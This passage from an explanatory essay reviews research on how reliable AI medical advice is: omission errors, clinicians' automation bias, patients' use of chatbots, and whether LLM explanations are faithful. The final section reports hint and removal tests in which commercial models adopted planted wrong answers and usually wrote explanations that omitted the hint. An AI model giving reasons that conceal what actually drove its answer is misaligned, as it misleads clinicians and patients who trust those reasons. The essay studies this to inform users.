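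The main results cover 20 LLMs and four retrieval-augmented tools for clinicians. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system's advice. Across all systems, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the infusion more slowly, with other drugs beforehand to reduce the reaction. A doctor who knows the guidance on severe infusion reactions could catch this mistake, because the answer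 explicitly recommends going ahead. The answer, in the shortened form that Wu and colleagues print, also lacks a referral to an allergy specialist, which the doctor could more easily overlook.

The percentages are not rates of injury to real patients. The LLM grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might provide without a reminder. The cases were also hard enough for a doctor to have consulted a specialist about them. These factors probably make the systems look more dangerous than they would be if a careful GP used them for routine questions. The rule that all three physicians had to agree on severity makes them look less dangerous. The comparison with doing nothing is more reliable than the percentages, since the same ratings apply to the systems and to doing nothing.

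### Why checking each line does not reveal omissions

If a good plan for a patient would include ten actions and an AI's plan consists of eight of them, a GP who checks all eight will find no mistakes. The plan has a *precision* of 100%, meaning that all its recommendations are appropriate, and a *recall* of 80%, meaning that it contains 80% of the appropriate actions. The GP can estimate precision by checking each recommendation, but to estimate recall she needs the full list of ten, which she is unlikely to have if she needs the AI's help.

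Nearly all the systems in NOHARM had lower recall than precision, and a reader can't judge recall from the answer. Wu and colleagues observe that a trusted but incomplete answer looks identical to a comprehensive one. Someone who knows the subject might at least notice a false statement.

To catch an omission, the GP has to get the missing item from somewhere other than the AI's answer. She may remember it, find it in a guideline, or ask the patient an open question, such as "What else do you take?" She is about as likely to remember it as she would be without the AI, or less likely if a fluent plan has already persuaded her that the matter is settled. Writing down her own plan before reading the AI's helps. In a dermatology experiment described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

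Clinicians are better at correcting a draft when they know from their own experience what it should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinician who reviews such a note has usually heard the conversation. Even so, the review says omissions in particular may be hard to identify. Editing also took clinicians a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft in one simulation.

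### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Researchers can plant errors to measure how well clinicians catch them. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians, who reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

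In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Omissions cannot fully explain the missed errors, because most of the physicians also missed the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine advice, which were on the page and which a quick search would have exposed. Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians could be even less vigilant in practice, where serious errors are probably rarer than four in 18. But this was a small simulation, and physicians might take more care with real patients. That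 care takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports from a large study of such a messaging system that errors and unnecessary details can leave physicians with more editing.

Training in the use of AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free suggestions. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical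 adjustment. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The 14-point gap is an average over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case where they appeared. It is less clear how much of this drop came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice, because no group worked without AI. The study also had no group of untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat.

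Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training received suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating based on the judgements of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the suggestions, though the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9. Physicians seem able to use a warning about where to look, but the trial does not show whether the benchmark figure or the colour-coded rating made the difference. The other LLMs may also be better at spotting planted errors than mistakes that LLMs tend to share.

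Expertise offers some protection. In a mammography study that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results for three levels of experience:

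| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the AI's wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases. They had the mammogram in front of them, so seeing the evidence was not enough to catch the errors reliably.

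Pathologists did much better in a trial of an AI system for examining lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted a wrong answer in a way that met the study's strict definition of harm in only 12 readings, or about one for every ten wrong answers. These pathologists could also examine the evidence themselves. One possible explanation is that a tissue slide often settles the question, whereas mammography ratings are graded judgements of suspicion on which competent radiologists may differ. Another is that the mammography study used invented advice with a high error rate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, gives the first explanation some support, concluding that people are more likely to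 defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to confirm.

Clinicians may not notice when an AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* covers 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than students with unchanged accuracy did, so they could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds but not whether it had improved their answers.

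The clinicians who most need AI's help are also among those most exposed to its bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from LLMs improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased LLM answers greatly reduced the gains. A hospital therefore can't solve this simply by reserving AI for clinicians who would catch its mistakes, because they may benefit least from it.

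### What clinicians do with good advice

Wu and colleagues also tested whether AI helps physicians with the NOHARM cases. They recruited 101 US generalists, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The order varied by physician.

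The score combined precision (P) and recall (R) in a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

For instance, a plan with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 score of 72%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a physician can't do well by recommending everything or by recommending only what is certain. Wu and colleagues also weighted actions by the harm at stake, counting severe harm 24 times as much as mild harm, and moderate harm eight times as much.

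Physicians scored modestly higher when they could use GPT-5.4 or any resource than when they had no AI, but they still scored below the leading models alone. Some physicians with access to AI didn't use it. Those who did sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians then left out of their plans. The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's suggestions in those chats, so they lost much of the benefit of using it by ignoring good advice.

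The calculation probably makes accepting everything look better than it would be in a clinic. The expert raters considered harm to the patient but not the time and money that each additional test or appointment takes. Physicians may also have left out counselling that they would have given in person but not written down. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises three other trials with similar results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI, whether it gave the first or second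 opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

One cause may be *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that researchers have found it in roughly 75% of studies on the topic, and most strongly among highly trained experts, including physicians. The same person can show automation bias in one case and be too sceptical in another, and it is difficult to tell the cases apart.

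### When should a clinician override the AI?

Consider again the GP who is right on 80% of yes-or-no treatment questions and the AI that is right on 95%. If their errors are independent, the AI alone is right on 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, of questions and the GP alone on 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%. In 100 questions, the results would be:

| | GP right | GP wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 19 |
| AI wrong | 4 | 1 |

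If the GP knows only that she and the AI disagree, she should follow the AI, which has a 19 in 23 (83%) chance of being right.

Real errors are seldom independent, because some questions are hard for everyone, but the AI would still be right in most disagreements. If the GP and the AI were both wrong on four questions instead of one, they would disagree on 17, and the AI would be right on 16 of them. Even if they never made a mistake on the same question, the AI would be right in 20 of 25 disagreements.

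Whether a doctor should trust her own judgment when she disagrees with an AI depends heavily on how accurate each of them is on that kind of question. Suppose a cardiologist is right 90% of the time about a heart condition and the AI is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, she would be right in 61% of their disagreements, so she should usually trust herself. The AI's overall accuracy could therefore lead her to trust it too much or too little on a particular kind of question.

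In the original example, the odds are 19 to 4 against the GP, so to override the AI she needs information that is more than 4.75 times as likely to be present when she is right as when the AI is right. A fact that the AI never received, such as the ibuprofen, could qualify. Suppose she has an important fact of this kind in half of the disagreements where she is right, but in only one in 20 of those where the AI is right. Such a fact is then 10 times as likely to be present when she is right, and having one shifts the odds to about 2 to 1 in her favour.

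A clinician's vague unease is weaker evidence. If she feels it in 60% of the disagreements in which she is right and 30% of those in which she is wrong, it only doubles the odds that she is right. The AI would still be right in about 70% of the disagreements in which she feels uneasy. Her unease would be a good reason to look something up, but not to overrule the AI.

If the GP overrode the AI only when she had an important fact that it lacked, she would correct two of its errors per 100 questions and introduce about one of her own. Her accuracy would be about 96%, one percentage point higher than the AI's.

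Several kinds of information could justify an override. A direct check can settle the matter, for instance if the AI recommended a reduced dose and the label plainly requires the full one. The GP may also have weighed the patient that morning, or know that the system often overlooks kidney disease. Even if the AI assessed the risks correctly, the GP should not prescribe an anticoagulant if the patient understands the risks and would rather accept a higher chance of stroke than take the drug. But the GP's general experience gives her no additional reason to override, because her 80% accuracy already reflects it.

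*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a similar calculation. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology made 736 decisions on multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Only the AI was right in 171 cases, and only the physician was right in 48. Physicians adopted the AI's answer in 64.3% of the 171 cases and kept their own in 64.6% of the 48. Overall, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

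The counts also show how the physicians would have done under two other policies:

| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Physician answers alone | 70.8% |
| Physician sees the AI's answer and decides | 82.6% |
| Physician always adopts the AI's answer | 87.5% |
| Physician always picks the right answer if either has it | 94.0% |

The physicians were better than chance at judging when to reject the AI's answer. They rejected it about 1.8 times as often when they alone were right as when the AI alone was right. But the AI was right in 171 of these 219 cases, so the ratio had to exceed about 3.6 for them to do better than if they had always followed it. They might have done better with real patients, because they could have known something the AI did not, whereas the written questions gave both the same facts. The estimate of how often they rejected wrong advice also rests on only 48 decisions.

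These figures raise a problem for the fourth criterion. The FDA wants clinicians to rely on their own judgement, and not primarily on the software. But a doctor who does this will make more mistakes on questions where the system is much more accurate than she is, unless she can tell when it is wrong. The principle is safer where nobody has established how accurate the system is, as with many treatment questions.

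A clinician can also be right to override an AI that is probably correct, if wrongly following it would do much more harm than wrongly overriding it. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the AI attributes it to a strained muscle while the GP suspects a heart attack. The odds are 4.75 to 1 that the AI is right, but an untreated heart attack usually does far more harm than an unnecessary trip to hospital. If the GP judges the harm to be more than 4.75 times as great, she should send the patient to hospital.

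## What can a patient check?

A patient usually cannot tell whether the medical claims in AI advice are true, whether the conclusion follows from them, or whether something important is missing. She can more easily check whether the advice fits her, because she knows her symptoms, history, medicines and priorities. A clinician or an AI system may lack much of this information unless she provides it. In experiments, however, people often left out information that chatbots needed, and rated inaccurate answers almost as highly as accurate ones.

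### What the patient knows

If the 82-year-old woman reads the apixaban advice herself, she can confirm her age, check her weight on the bathroom scales, and say whether she fears a stroke more than a serious bleed. She would have to look up the label's weight threshold of 60 kg, and she can't judge whether the system balanced her risks sensibly.

She also knows about the ibuprofen, the one fact that would expose the omission, but this helps only if she knows it matters or somebody asks. Her GP would recognise the danger but doesn't know about the tablets.

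Real patients are often in this position. Magee, Schwartz and colleagues (2025), in *Why patients fail to seek information on OTC product interactions*, analysed interviews from 2017 with 60 people taking apixaban, 55 of whom also took products sold without a prescription. Among the products that called for considering a change of treatment, ibuprofen was the most common, with 14 reports. Many patients had never thought about interactions. Some had taken painkillers like ibuprofen for years and saw no reason to ask about them. Others assumed that their doctors knew what they took and would warn them of any problem. But in the group's earlier survey of 771 apixaban patients, a third said they had not told their providers about such products. A patient may therefore feel reassured because her doctor hasn't warned her about ibuprofen, when the only reason is that the doctor doesn't know she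 takes it.

Teaching patients that anticoagulants interact with painkillers like ibuprofen helps, but many forget. *Effect of a short questionnaire (7VTE-Quest) on venous thromboembolism to guide education* describes a programme for patients with clots in their veins, in which almost half of those who at first knew about the interaction had forgotten it by the follow-up. It is probably safer to ask patients at every prescription what else they take, including anything from a supermarket. A patient using a chatbot can similarly list everything she takes. If she lists only what seems relevant, she is relying on medical knowledge she may not have.

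### What happens when people consult a chatbot

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people get medical help from LLMs in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and used ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to emergency care. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice, usually a search engine.

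The LLMs identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same LLMs identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at identifying conditions, which the control group did in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

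Some of the loss occurred because participants told the LLM too little. They often didn't know what information it needed, and tended to give it a little at a time. One participant left out details of where the pain was, and Command R+ missed the gallstones. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants whose scenario was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised seeking immediate care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. A patient would know whether her headache came on suddenly, but she might not know that this is one of the first things a doctor would ask.

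More information was lost between the LLMs' answers and the participants' decisions. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions. Participants adopted 1.33 of them, and only about a third of those were correct. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that the right condition often came up during the conversation but was missing from the final decision. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that answers often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. So even a patient who describes her symptoms perfectly may have to pick the right suggestion from a list, which is the task she is least able to do.

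*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the underlying problem the *preformulation gap*. In a benchmark question, someone has already selected and arranged the relevant facts. Patients arrive with a worry and a jumble of facts, and doctors do much of the sorting by asking questions.

The experiment may not match real use. The participants were not ill and had to remember their symptoms from a script, which a real patient would not need to do. The researchers also used the LLMs without the instructions that companies add to their chat products, and those instructions can change how an LLM responds to users.

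### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues tested LLMs from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with people using 2026 models. A much larger Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare the LLM DeepSeek with a search engine. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't appear to be public.

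Researchers have tested newer systems without human users. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) summarises a stress test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as stroke. If the description played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent care rose almost twelvefold. This is worrying because patients often play down their symptoms. But the 52% may partly reflect the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports tests of similar cases on several newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The results depended on whether the researchers used exam-style prompts or messages like those a patient might write.

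Newer models can also bury good advice. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a false assumption in a patient's question. In three, the correction took up at most 5% of the answer, and the rest could still help the patient do what she had asked about. For example, an answer might warn against a dangerous diet and then explain what to monitor while following it.

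Improving only the LLMs' medical knowledge would probably not have helped Bean's participants much, since these old models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. An LLM that asked the right questions and put its most important advice first might help much more. Researchers need to test 2026 models with people to find out whether they do this well enough.

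### The questions a chatbot does not ask

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 primary care questions to four chatbots in late 2024 and collected 888 answers. The questions were short, like search engine queries (for example, "How do I get rid of my headache?"). Without knowing which chatbot had written each answer, physicians judged whether it was as good as a written reply from a qualified specialist.

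The share of answers they rated problematic ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Unsafe answers, which could harm a patient who acted on them, ranged from 5% for Claude to about 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history.

GPT-4o's answer to a question about a constipated child included giving a baby water or a little diluted fruit juice. Babies under six months should not have water, because it can fatally disturb the salts in their blood. A parent knows her baby's age but may not know that it changes the advice, just as the woman on apixaban may not know that her ibuprofen matters. If the chatbot asked the baby's age first, the parent could supply the fact that makes the advice unsafe. All four chatbots also gave problematic answers about bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes depend heavily on how far along the pregnancy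 is.

These percentages apply to single replies to questions asked without background details. A parent who mentioned the baby's age might have received a safe answer. Only one physician rated each answer, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. The chatbots are also out of date, but the more recent *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) cites a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

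### Can lay readers recognise a bad answer?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with real questions from an online health service. They had answers from the service's doctors and from GPT-3, an early LLM, and four physicians sorted the GPT-3 answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten answers without knowing who had written them:

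| Source of the answer | Readers who called it valid | Average trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |

Participants were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of answer. They found the doctors' replies harder to understand, which may be why they trusted those replies less.

A lay reader's approval is weak evidence that an AI answer is accurate. Readers called 95% of the accurate answers valid, but also 87% of the inaccurate ones, so Goldman's ratio is about 1.1. A person who began with even odds that an answer was accurate should be only about 52% confident after a lay reader calls it valid. Rejection is more informative, but it was rare. Readers rejected 5% of the accurate answers and 13% of the inaccurate ones, so a rejection should lower the person's confidence from 50% to about 28%.

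Even these small differences may be due to chance, and the "low accuracy" answers included some that most of the physicians had marked as "maybe" accurate. The participants were also imagining themselves as the patient. Someone with the condition might know more about it or read more carefully, or might be too anxious to read well.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small later study of newer chatbots, reports a similar result. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three chatbots, while the lay people rated all three favourably. The lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. If this holds more widely, patients who prefer the clearest answer may sometimes be choosing a less accurate and complete one.

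One case shows how a true statement can mislead someone who can't judge whether it applies. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. He said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, but his doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. A single case can't establish how often this happens.

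### Which second checks add evidence?

OpenAI's terms of use, quoted in Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, tell people not to rely on its output as a "sole source". By Goldman's test, a second source helps only if it would probably disagree if the first were wrong.

If a patient asks the same chatbot again and gets the same answer, she learns little, because it has the same training and the same facts and may well repeat its mistake. A different answer is more useful because it shows that the advice depends on details she hadn't thought important. If one description of a headache leads to "rest" and another to "go to hospital", she should not just choose the answer she prefers. When she asks again, she can add facts she left out or ask the chatbot what other information would help.

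A second chatbot gives the patient a partly independent check. The four chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested failed on different questions more often than on the same ones, but all four gave problematic answers to nine questions. If two chatbots disagree, the patient knows that something may be wrong but not which one to believe. If she doesn't mention the ibuprofen to either, both are likely to miss it.

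Looking up the advice in a drug leaflet or on a public health website adds independent evidence if the patient finds the page herself and its authors did not rely on the same AI. This works best for narrow questions. She could find out within a minute whether apixaban and ibuprofen are safe together, but she would first have to suspect a problem. Leaflets can prompt that suspicion, though Magee and colleagues describe a patient who struggled with the many pages that came with the prescription. Broad searches about symptoms are less dependable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that the results can highlight severe or unlikely conditions and make people more anxious.

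A doctor or pharmacist can add the most, because they can ask about things the patient didn't know were relevant. A doctor can also examine her and read her record. Their opinion is independent only if they form it themselves, so the patient should describe her symptoms before mentioning what the chatbot said. But doctors can be hard to get in to see, and one of the apixaban patients said it took about three months to get an appointment. For a question about painkillers, a pharmacist may be much quicker.

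### When the alternative is no advice

Some people who ask a chatbot have no doctor to ask, or wouldn't bother one with the question. For them, the fair comparison is with what they would do without the chatbot. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review of four studies in which lay people chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time. A chatbot could improve on that without being as good as a doctor. Even the late-2024 chatbots gave acceptable answers to 57% to 78% of the questions Draelos and colleagues asked, judged by the standard of a specialist's written reply.

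It is less clear whether people decide better with a chatbot than with no help. Bean's trial doesn't settle this, because the control group could use search engines and other sources. It does suggest that people who can already search the web may gain little from a chatbot when choosing what to do, at least with the older models.

Chatbots can be useful even when their advice is poor. A doctor writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient whose chatbot made a dramatic recommendation based on a mildly abnormal test result. The recommendation lacked context, but it led the patient to look at the results and ask the doctor about them. People also say that AI helps them understand their symptoms and possible causes, which may make a short appointment more productive.

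In that case the doctor could correct the error because the chatbot had alarmed the patient. False reassurance is harder to catch, since a person who believes her headache is a migraine may never call anyone. Unnecessary visits also take time and money, and can lead to unnecessary tests. But when a symptom is severe or new, advice to stay at home needs a second opinion more than advice to see a doctor, because a patient who goes to the doctor will get one anyway.

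## Do the reasons an AI states show how it reached its answer?

An AI's stated reasons may leave out whatever decided its answer and still read just as well. In one experiment with medical exam questions, three commercial LLMs usually adopted a wrong answer that researchers had planted in the question, and two of them almost never mentioned it in their explanations. Even if the stated reasons don't show how an LLM reached its answer, they can still be good, and a GP can check them like any other argument. But she can't rely on them to learn what else influenced the answer or to predict how the LLM will handle her next patient.

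### Plausible, correct and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its reader, *medically correct* if its facts and inferences are right, and *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. The AI that recommended 2.5 mg of apixaban for the 82-year-old woman gave her age and her weight of 58 kg as the reason. This explanation is plausible, and the drug's label shows that it is medically correct. It is faithful only if her age and weight led to the recommendation. The AI might instead recommend 2.5 mg for almost any woman over 80, because its training text often mentions that dose alongside such patients. The explanation would then be unfaithful, though still medically correct.

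An explanation can also be faithful but medically wrong. If an LLM lowers the dose for everyone over 75 and says so, it accurately describes the rule it used, but that rule isn't on the label. This error is comparatively safe because a GP who looks up the label will see it. A correct and faithful explanation can also seem implausible. The woman may find it hard to believe that gaining 3 kg would double her dose, but under the label it would if her creatinine is below the threshold.

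*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how the LLM Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, but the explanation leaves out the lookup table.

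### How to test an explanation from outside

Most researchers cannot see inside commercial LLMs, so they change the question and watch what happens to the answer. In one test, they remove something that the explanation cites. If the patient's weight decided the dose, deleting it should usually change the answer. In another, they add an influence, such as the line "Hint: the correct answer is B". If the LLM chooses A without the hint and B with it, the researchers know what changed the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

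The planted-influence test comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer in the examples always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified the wrong answers in their explanations without ever mentioning the pattern.

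A GP can run a simple version of these tests herself by opening a new conversation, changing the woman's weight to 75 kg, giving a normal creatinine and asking again. The dose should rise to 5 mg. If it stays at 2.5 mg, the LLM isn't applying the rule it cited. If it rises, she has some evidence that weight affects the answer, but none about influences she didn't vary.

### Three commercial systems on exam questions

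Afolabi and colleagues ran both kinds of test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* on three 2025 models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They used 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

For the removal test, each system gave up to five reasoning steps and copied the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers blanked out one of these quotations at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps. The researchers concluded that the systems probably often wrote their reasons to fit an answer they had reached in some other way.

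In the same study, removing a quotation was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong. For ChatGPT, the rates were 31% and 5%. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so its accuracy still fell slightly, from 92% to 90%. Claude's fell from 86% to 78% and Gemini's from 89% to 84%. The quoted evidence therefore seems to have helped overall.

The low share of steps that mattered is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks. One question described a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which point to a rare immune disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said he had been hospitalized several times with bacterial infections, so a doctor who relied on the infections would have given the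 same answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the general point in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information given elsewhere.

The hint test doesn't have this problem, and its results are more worrying:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
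|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Chose the wrong answer that the hint named | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Correct after a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them, so mentioning them did not improve its answers, though it would have warned a reader. Claude mentioned none of the correct hints.

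The researchers acknowledge that LLMs trained to follow instructions can be expected to accept a blunt statement that an answer is correct. But someone who reads only the explanation would think the system had worked the answer out from the patient's symptoms. A GP who types "I think this is a strained muscle" and receives a reasoned agreement may believe she has a second opinion. The systems chose the hinted answer 99% to 100% of the time when it was right and 74% to 85% of the time when it was wrong. If they treated her suggestion the same way, then by Goldman's ratio their agreement should raise her confidence only from 50% to between 54% and 57%. The study tested only explicit hints, and a tentative suggestion might have less effect. She can avoid the problem by asking for the system's opinion before giving her own.

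The researchers also repeated the answer-position test, putting the right answer at B in each of three examples. The models then wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. These newer models may be harder to mislead in this way, or the exam questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter.

When physicians and lay people rated the systems' answers to patient questions, the physicians scored all three systems almost equally for logical consistency, from 4.02 to 4.10 out of 5, but their scores for completeness ranged from 2.98 for Gemini to 4.19 for ChatGPT. Logical consistency was a poor guide to whether an answer was complete, and so were the lay readers' favourable ratings. Neither group could rate faithfulness, because the text of an answer doesn't show what produced it.

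The study was small, and explanations in the hint test were limited to two to four sentences. Longer explanations might have mentioned more hints. The researchers also searched for mentions using set phrases, which can miss subtle acknowledgements.

### Do correct and consistent answers come with real reasons?

The reasons an LLM states may not be the ones behind its answer, even when the answer is correct or the LLM gives it consistently. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* with six LLMs and 150 exam questions. Each LLM listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). It was also lower for questions that an LLM answered more consistently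 over ten attempts (correlation −0.47).

Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency are poor signs of faithfulness, which seems right. But it doesn't follow that correct answers come with less faithful reasons, because the test gives lower scores when an answer has more support than it needs. Suppose an AI applies the apixaban label perfectly and recommends the full dose unless it can confirm at least two of the three criteria for reducing it. The 82-year-old woman meets exactly two, so removing either her age or her weight changes the dose, and the explanation scores 100%. Another patient of the same age and weight also has high creatinine. Removing any one of the three facts leaves two, so the dose never changes and the explanation scores 0%. The AI followed the same rule for both patients, and the second had the stronger case for the reduced dose.

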